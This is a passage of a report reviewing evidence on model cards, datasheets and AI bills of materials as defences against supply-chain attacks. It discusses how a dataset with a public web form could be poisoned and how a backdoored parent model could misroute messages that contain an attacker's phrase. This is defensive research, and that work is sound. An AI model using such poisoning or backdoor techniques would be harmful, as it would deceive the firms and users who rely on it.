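Software can also write the text itself. In the 2022 survey, about 85% of the environmental impact sections matched the standard wording of two automatic training tools. These sections may well be accurate, since the tool that trains a model is well placed to record its emissions, but they don't show that anyone thought about the subject. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found a similar pattern in program-generated inventories, where the required fields were always present but fields such as limitations were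 often empty.

More recent tools use language models to write whole cards, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). If B's publisher never recorded that D included messages from a public web form, such a tool cannot recover that fact. It could still produce a fluent paragraph about customer messages from retailers, and the card would look more complete but still omit the important information about the web form.

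Some scoring rules give credit for answers that don't provide the requested information. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which describes another automatic card writer, uses a completeness index that gives full marks to any field marked as not applicable. D's publisher could raise its score by marking a question about outside contributions as not applicable. Wan and colleagues award some points to a company that says it lacks the information and names the party that has it. This is fair to an honest company, but the reader still doesn't have the information.

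Mamirov and colleagues also used software to score 50 models. For each topic, their system searched the web for public documents, and three language models then voted on how detailed the documents were. This cost less than $3 in total. The models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety evaluations (116). Each of these topics is worth four points per model, so the models lost 74% of the available points on deception. The ranking depends partly on the weights. Naming the models that a model derives from is worth only one point, so even if all 50 developers had failed to do it, the total loss would have been 50 points, less than half the loss for any of these three topics.

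The two scoring systems can give very different results for the same company. Mamirov and colleagues scored xAI at about 80%, among the best, while Wan and colleagues ranked it joint last with 14 out of 100. The scores cover different topics and probably different xAI models, so both could be correct under their own rules, but a buyer who saw only one score would get a very different impression of the company depending on which it was.

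It is also unclear how far to trust the automatic scores, because Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers. Wan and colleagues did compare an AI agent with their own team on six companies. For an average of 13 items per company, the agent found information that the team had missed, but for eight it missed information that the team had found. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check its work.

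### Whether the entries are true

The best-known check of whether dataset documentation is accurate comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning experts. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared their licences with the labels on popular hosting sites. Licence labels were missing in more than 70% of cases, and the error rate was above 50%.

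A licence is among the easiest facts to get right, because the creator has usually published it somewhere, and the errors suggest that information is lost or changed as people copy and repackage datasets. A wrong licence label does not make a dataset dangerous, but if D's hub page has one, the firm should also wonder whether the page describes the right version of D. The error rate for licences probably doesn't apply to every field, though, because a creator who writes a datasheet for their own data knows the data better than someone who uploads a copy.

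Performance claims can also be unreliable. Chae and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jiang and colleagues that found a significant gap between the performance model publishers claimed and what people got when they deployed the models independently. Such a gap can arise without dishonesty. For example, B could sort 94% of D's messages correctly but do much worse on the firm's because the firm's customers write differently.

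Few such checks seem to exist, partly because outsiders can verify only some kinds of statement. The firm can run B on its own messages, and it can read the file format from the files. It cannot confirm that 196,000 of D's messages came from three retailers, because a message from a retailer and one from a stranger may look the same. It also cannot confirm that someone reads a sample of new contributions each month. The statements that matter most for poisoning are mostly ones that outsiders cannot verify.

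*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) adds that datasheets have no system for scoring a dataset's quality, and that many authors give only superficial answers to questions about the people who labeled the data. A datasheet with the entry "contractors chose the labels" is complete and may be true, but the firm still doesn't know whether anyone checked the contractors' work.

### Security content

None of these surveys counted how many cards include a file's hash, a warning about an unsafe file format, or a statement of whether strangers could add to the training data. The early surveys sorted cards by the headings of the usual templates, so in 2022 a card could count as complete with no information about attacks.

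The 288 cards that contain a word from the information security list are the closest thing to a recent count of cards that discuss security, but the true number is almost certainly lower. The list omits "poisoning" and "backdoor", and some of its words, such as "malware" and "phishing", are as likely to refer to misuse of a model as to an attack on it. Testing whether a model will write phishing emails is useful, but the firm still wouldn't know from that whether anyone had tampered with the model.

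The scoring system of Mamirov and colleagues has a similar emphasis. Out of 100 points, it gives five to cyber risk (grouped with weapons and harmful manipulation), four to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and two to robustness against attack. It has no item for signatures or hashes.

The index by Wan and colleagues has better evidence on security, but only for large companies. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed measures to prevent theft of their model's weights. Earlier research had found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to their index, because some companies made new disclosures in response to it. If they are right, asking a specific question and publishing the score can lead companies to disclose information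 that they did not disclose after making a general promise.

Anthropic and Google earned the point for theft measures even though both had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that a company can outline such measures with little or no harm to security. Companies did less well on monitoring after release, earning an average of 43% of the points in that category, which includes bug bounties, procedures for reporting vulnerabilities and the disclosure of major security incidents.

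B's weights are already public, so theft is not the firm's concern. No comparable index covers small publishers like the one that made B. Researchers could fill much of this gap with fairly little effort. They could randomly sample a few hundred model cards from models that other people have built on, and have two people check each card for the parent model, the file format, a hash and the origin of the data. They could then compare the stated file format and hash with the files.

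## Whether documentation changes what developers and users do

Experiments suggest that documentation can change what people notice and write down, but most of the experiments are small. They measured outcomes such as attention to ethics, bias in predictions or number of downloads, and none counted successful attacks.

### The BookCorpus datasheet

BookCorpus is a collection of free novels and other books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT gathered in 2014 from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. Google used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Its creators published a short description and six summary statistics, including a total of 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent later worked through every question in the datasheet template on the creators' behalf in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021).

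Bandy and Vincent found a fault even when answering the question about the number of records. They compared the files and found at most 7,185 different books, of which 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times. They also found 98 empty files and 655 files shorter than the creators' 20,000-word minimum. One sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy occurred 788 times.

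This is good evidence that filling in a datasheet can uncover faults that many expert users have missed. It is weaker evidence that the template itself made the difference, because two researchers examining the dataset closely might have found the same faults without it. The datasheet also came after Google and OpenAI had trained their models, so it could help only later users.

Bandy and Vincent came across one security problem, a vulnerability in the creators' website that let them download the dataset even though it was no longer public. They reported this to the creators. They found the vulnerability because they needed the files, not because a question in the template led them to it. Being able to download the files doesn't show that an outsider could have changed them.

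Their answers also reveal a way to poison the data. The creators took free English books above a certain length from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own work. A stranger could therefore have placed text in the training set by publishing a long enough free book there before the creators collected the data. The public web form in D's datasheet creates a similar opening. Bandy and Vincent recorded the relevant facts, but they were not looking for attacks, and the three deficiencies they highlight are copyright violations, duplicates and an excess of certain genres. A publisher who fills in a standard datasheet usually won't be looking for attacks either.

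### Prompts for people writing model cards

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) tested whether software could get model builders to write better model cards. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel beside the notebook where a data scientist writes and runs code. The panel lists the card's sections, explains each one and links to good examples. DocML also warns the writer about empty sections before export and can connect sections to the code they describe.

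All 16 participants had shared at least one model before. The researchers told all of them about model cards and gave the tool to eight, chosen at random. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook on the software libraries, the training settings and the description of the data. The researchers did not mention these errors. Participants had about 40 minutes to choose and document one of two models, then build another and update the card.

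Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. If the tool made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in five. A technical fault also kept one of the three from accessing the tool until the end of the second task, so the tool probably wasn't the reason for that person's entry.

DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The group with the tool corrected nine of the 24 planted errors (three per person), and the group without it corrected ten. Similarly, a prompt about poisoning might lead the publisher of B's card to add a paragraph on the subject but leave a false statement about software libraries uncorrected.

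Bhat and colleagues note that participants had little time and were still learning the tool. They also say the study could not measure the effect of reminders well, since both groups had just heard about model cards. The tool might make more difference to developers who would otherwise never think of writing a model card.

### Engineers who read a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested the effect of documentation on readers. Twenty-three machine learning engineers and students thought aloud for up to about 25 minutes while planning a face recognition system meant to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour at a chain of jewelry stores. Everyone received a project description and 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a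 datasheet that used Gebru and colleagues' questions.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). The difference of 30 percentage points is large, but with so few people, a gap at least that big would arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

The way the engineers used the datasheet makes a real effect more plausible. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement. Three of them remarked on its length and left it, but came back when they had questions about the data. Four people raised their first ethical problem while reading it. One engineer dismissed most of the entries as irrelevant until reaching the question of whether anyone had analysed the impact on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer began to feel uncomfortable about using the photographs. A reader at the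 firm could react the same way if D's datasheet honestly answered "no" to the question about checking outside contributions.

All four engineers who considered looking for a different dataset had the datasheet. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the firm rejecting B after reading its card. Such a split would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, but Boyd set out to study how engineers notice and understand problems, and this is one of many comparisons possible from the transcripts. The engineers also only had to talk about replacing the data, not find another dataset, pay for it or explain the delay to a manager. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project.

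A datasheet would probably do less for security than for ethics. Boyd had openly acknowledged two of the problems in the datasheet: the photographs came mostly from white men, and the people in them had not necessarily consented. Few real publishers are so frank. Bias in face recognition was also already well known, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. All 12 engineers without a datasheet eventually named an ethical problem, though eight did so only in the interview afterwards. The datasheet may therefore have worked mainly by reminding people of problems they already knew about, which it can't do for the practitioners who have never heard of poisoning.

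### From noticing a problem to fixing it

A developer who notices a problem may still fail to fix it. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment and examined the finished programs. They gave some participants a short warning or a guide, which are comparable to parts of a datasheet, but they did not test datasheets themselves.

About 400 engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp, wrote programs to predict people's scores on a math test from biographical information. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

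- training data from a skewed sample of people
- training data without this fault
- the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the skewed data, the reminder and a guide, free of jargon, to correcting for a skewed sample

The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors vary less rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the programs from this group were worse than those from engineers who received only the reminder. Better data reduced bias, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers putting in more effort.

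The results give reason to doubt that a security section will work by teaching developers about countermeasures. The firm could read that D is open to poisoning, look up a method for cleaning training data, and apply it badly or not at all. The results also show why a researcher should test the finished system. If Cowgill and colleagues had measured only accuracy, the reminder would have appeared to reduce bias.

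### Interactive model cards

An interactive model card lets readers probe the model from the card itself. Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes a trial of three model card formats with eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. They found an ordinary card for a small language model concise and readable. A few really liked the fully interactive card, but most found it overwhelming, and several suggested offering it as an extra layer for advanced readers. They liked a partly interactive card somewhat better than the fully interactive one.

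The trial had no comparison group and gave participants no decision to make, so it shows which layouts people like but not whether a layout leads to better choices. Respondents in the trial most wanted to know a model's task, its training data, how to run it, its biases and limitations, and its licence. Hugging Face's summary of their answers does not mention security.

They ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among those they would read first, and it was also the hardest to write. That difficulty may help explain why so few cards had a limitations section in 2022. Hugging Face responded by building a tool that suggests text for the section, based on the cards of popular models of the same type. As with other automatic text, the firm can't learn about a weakness peculiar to B from these suggestions.

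An interactive card for model B would let the firm type in its own customers' messages and see where B sends them. The firm could quickly check the 94% accuracy reported on the card this way, though it could not quickly find a backdoor.

### Adding cards to 42 models

*What's documented in AI?* tested whether adding a model card changes how often people download a model, using 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

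The researchers also followed 92 similar models without changing their cards. The estimated effect is the change in downloads for the models with new cards, minus the change for the other models over the same weeks. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a general fall in traffic.

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their weekly downloads | Change in the comparison group |
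|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval +10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The results suggest a substantial effect in the second batch but none in the larger first batch. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may explain the first result, because people download less then. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison group went through the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that happened to become popular in those weeks could account for much of the increase.

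Even a reliable increase in downloads would be weak evidence of better security. Some downloads are automated, so a firm whose servers fetch B every night is counted many times even if no one rereads the card. Download counts also don't record what users do afterward. If the firm read a warning and loaded B more safely, that would still count as one download.

A good security warning should reduce downloads of the model it describes. If B's card said that strangers had contributed to D, some firms would choose another model, and the warning would look like a failure in a study that measured success by downloads. If 40 minutes of writing can raise downloads by 29%, an attacker could also use a card to promote a poisoned model or a lookalike of B.

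### Why popular models have longer cards

Other researchers have looked for a link between documentation and popularity without changing any cards. Yang and colleagues found that the 31% of Hugging Face datasets with a non-empty card accounted for 95.0% of all dataset downloads. However, just 82 of the 24,065 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, so the 95.0% mostly reflects the popularity of those few datasets.

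Two studies from 2026 compared models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted how many words each model's card shared with the template in NIST's 2025 outline, then calculated the rank correlation between that count and the model's downloads. A rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are in exactly the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. *Learning From the Best* covered 66,909 models and compared the most popular tenth with the least popular four-fifths.

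| Study | Models | Measure of the card | Link with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and Keyrouz | 16 from across the range of downloads | Words shared with the NIST outline | Correlation of 0.31 |
| Bajcsy and Keyrouz | 92 with fewer than 100,000 downloads | Words shared with the NIST outline | Correlation of 0.33 |
| Bajcsy and Keyrouz | The most popular models | Words shared with the NIST outline | Correlation of −0.04 |
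| *Learning From the Best* | Popular and unpopular, by downloads | Length | Medians of 451 and 234 words |
| *Learning From the Best* | Popular and unpopular, by likes | Length | Medians of 483 and 240 words |

A correlation of 0.31 among 16 models could easily be due to chance. The correlation among 92 models probably isn't, but it may reflect only card length, because longer cards usually share more words with any template. Bajcsy and Keyrouz used likes only to help choose the most popular models, and did not correlate likes with the cards.

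The paper's word counts also seem to be wrong. It reports that the words "available", "base" and "robustness" never occur across more than 1.5 million model cards, which is hard to believe and suggests a text-processing error. Such an error may not affect the correlations much, but the count for "robustness" is not good evidence that developers never write about it.

*Learning From the Best* found a more reliable difference in card length, though it is smaller than the medians may suggest. In a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time. Length was also the most useful of the 26 features a program used to predict which models were popular. The "unpopular" models all had at least two likes, because the study excluded about 900,000 models with fewer, and B might well be among those excluded.

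Popular models also had more code examples and more links to research papers and GitHub. Yang and colleagues found a usage section in 33.2% of dataset cards, although Hugging Face's template didn't include one. Much of the extra text may therefore help people run a model rather than decide whether to trust it. Popular models were also a little more likely to use Safetensors, which is directly relevant to security because, unlike pickle, the format can't run commands. But a model's file format isn't evidence of whether anyone read its card.

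*Learning From the Best* does not claim that longer cards make models popular, and popularity could instead lead to longer cards. When a model becomes popular, its publisher may update the card to answer users' questions, and more people have a reason to contribute corrections and examples. The data all come from a single day, 28 February 2026, so they can't show whether a card grew before or after its model became popular. A third factor, such as company size, could also explain both the popularity and the longer cards, since large companies have well-known models and employ people to write documentation.

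These findings are compatible with the near-zero link between downloads and governance-related words that Chae and colleagues found among the 500 most-downloaded models. *Learning From the Best* compared popular models with a much less popular group, where cards vary more. Bajcsy and Keyrouz's correlation of −0.04 among the most popular models in their study fits the same pattern. The studies also measured different things. A developer can double a card's length by adding code examples without mentioning governance.

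### What a trial with real attacks would need

Appel's proposed trial would measure security directly by attacking the systems of two groups of staff, one required to write security documentation and one not. Appel suggests using both targeted attacks, which try to make a system do something specific, and untargeted ones, which aim to cause general harm. The researchers could also compare how much security information the two groups' documents contain. If the requirement did not seem to improve security, this comparison would help them tell whether staff had ignored it or had met it without any benefit.

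Suppose that attacks succeed against 40% of the systems without the documentation, and that the documentation reduces this to 30%. The number of systems needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.40, $p_2$ is 0.30 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The top of the fraction comes to about 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, so each group needs about 356 systems, or 712 in total.

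The number of systems needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If documentation cut the success rate from 40% to 20%, about 82 systems per group would be enough. If it cut the rate only to 35%, each group would need about 1,470. By the same formula, Boyd would have needed about 42 engineers per group, instead of 11 and 12, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the study.

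The formula also assumes that systems are independent, but systems built by the same team tend to share strengths and weaknesses. If each team built five systems and the correlation between a team's systems was 0.2, the trial would need 1.8 times as many systems, or about 641 per group. Staff in the two groups would have to avoid sharing advice, and the testers should not know which systems had the documentation.

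The choice of attacks also matters. If half of the successful attacks came through software libraries, which a security section in a model card would hardly affect, the documentation would have to stop half of the other successful attacks to reduce the overall rate from 40% to 30%.

Few organisations have 700 AI systems that they would let someone attack. It would be more practical to give several hundred engineers the same task, as Cowgill and colleagues did, and test the results automatically. Each engineer could receive a copy of D containing poisoned messages and build a model to sort customer messages. Half of them, chosen at random, would also receive a datasheet that mentions the public web form. The researchers would then enter a message containing the attacker's phrase and count how many of the finished models kept it out of the fraud queue. This would test the benefit to readers,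 which Appel's design largely doesn't measure. A third group could receive a datasheet that also states that an attacker could use the form, to test whether engineers recognise the danger without being told.

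## Bills of materials for AI systems

A datasheet helps only if someone reads it and recognises the danger. A bill of materials relies less on attentive readers because software can search it and issue alerts. It works best when a component has a clear name and a publicly known flaw, which is true of many software libraries but few models or datasets.

### From a list to a repair

Suppose the firm's product uses version 2.3 of a software library, and a researcher discovers that every version before 2.4 lets an attacker take over the computer. An inventory should get the firm from the discovery to a repair in four steps:

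1. A tool has already read the product's files and listed every library in them, including those that the firm never chose but that its chosen libraries need.
2. The tool has given each library a standard identifier.
3. A scanner compares the identifiers with a database of known vulnerabilities and reports a match for version 2.3.
4. The firm looks up which of its products contain the library and upgrades them to version 2.4.

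The third step depends on shared names. *TAIBOM* (2025) lists two of the systems involved: Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard scheme for naming software, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public collection of disclosed vulnerabilities. Another common identifier, the package URL, gives a package's source, name and version in one line. Most inventory tools stop after the second step. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (Di Penta, 2025) points out that these tools list components and versions, and the recipient needs other software to find out which ones are vulnerable.

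The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the baseline for ordinary software inventories in July 2026. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* has 17 data fields, up from seven in the 2021 version. The new fields include a hash and a licence for each component. The update also extends coverage from the libraries a product uses directly to the libraries those depend on, at any depth.

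CISA wants full coverage because a firm should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect it if the affected component isn't in its inventory. This would save a lot of work, but a single missing entry could make the conclusion wrong and leave the firm worse off than if it had searched its systems by hand.

Once a vulnerability is public, the supplier can also issue a machine-readable advisory in a format such as Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). For example, the supplier might state that its product contains the affected library but never uses the faulty part, so customers need not respond urgently.

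### What the G7 agencies recommend

CISA's baseline applies to AI software but has no AI-specific fields. It also lets authors leave out files that contain no code, which could include D and perhaps B's weights. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have worked on a separate list for AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the concept in June 2025. The detailed list followed in May 2026, after negotiations led by the German and Italian agencies. The French agency's announcement, ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the list as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such an inventory.

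The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it could hold for the firm's product |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the inventory, when and with which tool; a signature; how components depend on each other |
| System level properties | 9 | The product's name, version and components, and how messages move between them |
| Models | 13 | B's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, training and licence |
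| Datasets properties | 10 | D's name, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the product needs in order to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Defences, certifications, the producer's security policy and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

Dataset provenance may be the most valuable element for the firm. It covers who contributed to the data, how the publisher collected it and how people labeled it, so an honest publisher would mention the public web form in D's entry.

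The list handles two other important facts less well: a model's parent and its file format. It has no separate element for the parent, so an author could record the link from B to A as a dependency relationship, which covers components derived from other components, or mention it in the general description of B. If authors choose different places, a search for A's descendants will miss some of them. None of the 13 model elements covers the file format, so an inventory could include all of them without showing that B is a pickle file.

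The agencies call the elements "minimum" but say they are not mandatory. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that the list therefore cannot serve as a baseline. They also find some elements, such as security controls, too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently. They would start with a shorter list that gives each model's name, version, identifiers, licence, supplier, original developer and parent, along with a hash or similar check and a link to further documentation.

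Their list would explicitly include A's name in B's entry. However, they leave a dataset's original sources for later, because downstream users often can't identify or verify them. D's publisher could therefore complete the shorter list without mentioning the web form. More publishers would probably complete the shorter list, but the G7 list is more likely to expose poisoned data if publishers fill it in honestly.

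### An entry for model B

Most inventories use one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities.

Rajbahadur and colleagues helped extend SPDX to AI. The working group held 82 meetings with 92 participants, considered 103 possible fields and settled on 36, which became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. Only five fields are compulsory for a model and six for a dataset. The group chose these partly because real projects were likely to have the information already. This makes the format easier to adopt, but the information publishers already have would not always reveal an attack. The group checked whether the format was relevant and practical by comparing it with regulations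 and industry needs, in ten interviews and in a case study at one company, but did not test it against attacks.

A shortened CycloneDX inventory with entries for B and D could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "model-b",
      "version": "1.2",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-team/model-b@4f1c2a9",
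      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9be0...71d3" }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "model-a" }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text-classification",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "dataset-d" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "dataset-d",
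      "name": "dataset-d"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "purl" line gives the package URL, which points to one exact revision of B on the hub. The hash is shortened here. The "pedigree" lines name A as B's parent, and the "datasets" line points to the separate entry for D. The firm's full inventory would also list the libraries that load and run B, each as a component of type "library".

With this entry, a scanner that received a warning about A could find B within seconds. But the format requires only a type and a name for each component, so the inventory would still be valid if its author deleted the lines about A and D. The third party that made B knows about A and D, but a firm that generates its own inventory from B's files may not.

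### Why matching is harder for models and data

If a researcher finds a backdoor in A, the process that works for a software library could still fail in several places, even if the firm has the full entry.

A component listed in a bill of materials may have no matching vulnerability notice. Public vulnerability databases were developed for flaws in code, and a typical record gives a product and a range of versions. Nobody seems to have published a count of records about weights or training data. Such records are probably rare, because backdoors are hard to find and a researcher who finds one may not know where to report it. Notices about models are possible, since the database that Nguyen and colleagues used had flagged almost 17,000 of them. But scanning a file for dangerous code is much easier than discovering that a particular phrase makes a model misbehave.

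The G7 list has an element for known vulnerabilities, but a link to the producer's own security page is enough to fill it. For B, the link would go to a page run by the third party, which does not know that A contains a backdoor.

Identifiers can also fail to match. Friedman and Leiserson warn that model names are not always unique and that organisations reuse or abbreviate them. Datasets can have several nicknames, and some change so often that a date has to serve as the version number. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) notes that names and versions may differ between package managers, operating systems and vendor-patched copies, and recommends relying on hashes instead. A hash would help if the firm had the exact file named in a warning. But if someone converts a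 backdoored model to another format, the new file has a different hash and probably still has the backdoor.

Hosted models are even harder to inventory. If the firm sent its messages to a model on someone else's servers, it would have no file to inspect, and the provider could replace the model without changing its name. The inventory would then describe a model the firm no longer uses. CISA says cloud software changes so often that new inventories could overwhelm both the producer and the operator, although automated snapshots could help. Friedman and Leiserson add that an AIBOM can't fully capture a system's state at a given moment, especially if the system draws on outside data and tools while it runs.

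According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these entries will often be missing for the most widely used models. They want authors to record such gaps explicitly. For software, CISA also asks authors to state whether they don't know the missing information or are withholding it. If D's publisher marks the source of some messages as unknown, nobody can have checked who wrote them, but if the publisher is withholding the source, the firm can at least ask for it.

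Even after a successful match, a model is harder to repair than a software library. The firm can replace version 2.3 of a library with version 2.4, usually with little work. Removing a backdoor from B may require someone to find a clean parent model and repeat the fine-tuning, and until then the firm can only switch to another model or take the product offline.

The G7 agencies warn that an inventory is not enough by itself. This applies especially to models, because the scanners and advisories that should accompany an inventory deal mostly with code. For now, an AIBOM is likely to be most useful for the ordinary libraries in an AI product. Friedman and Leiserson, like the G7 agencies, treat a normal software inventory as a necessary part of an AIBOM, and developers often report vulnerable libraries as a problem.

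### How complete generated inventories are

The largest study of AIBOMs measured how much information software can collect from public model pages. Erfan and colleagues started with records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran each one through a free generator from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security tools and guidance. The generator writes an inventory in CycloneDX format and gives it a completeness score out of 100:

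$$\text{score} = P \times \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\text{fields present in category } i}{\text{all fields in category } i} \times W_i$$

$W_i$ is the number of points available in a category, and $P$ is a penalty for missing fields that the tool labels critical or important. The average score was 54.31, and the category averages show how each category contributed to it.

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
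|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before the penalty | 100 | | 57.00 |

An inventory that lacks five or more important fields loses 5% of its points. Multiplying 57.0 by 0.95 gives about 54.2, very close to the reported average, which suggests most inventories received this penalty. They would have lost another 10% or 20% if they had lacked critical fields.

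The scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7, so even the least complete inventory earned almost half the points. The required fields help explain this, because the generator can fill in all of them (the format's name and version, a serial number and the inventory's version) without help from the model's publisher.

The generator also seems to be responsible for some of the low figures. Seven model card fields were empty in all 97,940 inventories, including intended use, ethical considerations, training information, and metrics. If one publisher in 10,000 had stated an intended use in a form the tool could find, about ten inventories would have included it. Yet in 2022, about three-quarters of the model cards on Hugging Face had a section on training, and Mamirov and colleagues found test metrics in more than 90 of 100 cards.

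Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. This is almost certainly the main reason the seven fields were empty, so the 19.51% understates what publishers have written, though it's unclear by how much. Metadata shows a similar pattern. Almost every inventory stated the model's purpose and supplier, none stated its degree of autonomy or the standards it met, and only four named a field of application. Nearly every model had the same 40% for metadata, which publishers' habits are very unlikely to explain.

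The description field had an entry in 99.99% of the inventories, but only 211 of these entries (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. Here, too, the publisher may have written a good description that the generator failed to copy.

The figure for datasets is probably more informative, because it is above zero and varies between models. The inventories listed at least one dataset for 39.35% of the models. A firm warned about a poisoned dataset could not use the inventories to check whether the other three-fifths were trained on it. Among models with a link to a research paper, 64.93% had a dataset listed, compared with 35.35% of the rest. But a dataset's name doesn't show whether strangers could contribute to it.

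A high score is little reason to trust a model. Many of the 269 models with the top score were repackaged copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. Anyone who repackages a model can change it, so a copy needs more checking than the original. A hash and a parent model are the fields that would help most with that check, but Erfan and colleagues don't report on either individually. They inspected 100 inventories by hand to confirm that they had recorded the scores correctly, but not to check whether the entries were true.

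For these reasons, a rise in the average score would be hard to interpret. For example, a better generator could raise it even if publishers added no documentation.

### Whether software inventories are accurate

Developers have used SBOMs for ordinary software longer than they have used bills of materials for AI systems, so there is more evidence on how well SBOMs work. CISA says the technology has improved enough since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data, but studies from the past year are less encouraging.

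In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested the inventory generator built into GitHub on 10,000 popular projects in ten programming languages. None of the inventories fully met the 2021 baseline, because all lacked the supplier's name. This gap is fairly harmless, and CISA has since replaced that field because people found it ambiguous. More seriously, the generator listed indirect dependencies only when it had the version of the library that required them. Without exact versions, a scanner can't reliably determine whether a vulnerability applies.

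Different tools also produce different inventories for the same project. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), agreement between tools on which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%. Tools also agreed poorly with their own earlier versions, so updating a tool could change a firm's inventory even if its product hadn't changed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to deliberate design choices and to standards that don't define precisely which dependencies belong in an inventory.

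These differences affect how many problems a firm sees. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison of nine scanning tools, whose counts of vulnerable dependencies in the same application ranged from 17 to 332. It also cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, which are bundles of software ready to run on a server. About half contained manually installed packages, and leading inventory tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations.

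The accuracy of an inventory depends heavily on whether the project has a lock file, where a package manager records the exact version of every library it installed. *Mind the Gap* found that without a lock file, tools disagreed more or produced an empty inventory. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran two popular tools on lock files from a collection of 2,414 Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The tools agreed perfectly and were 100% accurate.

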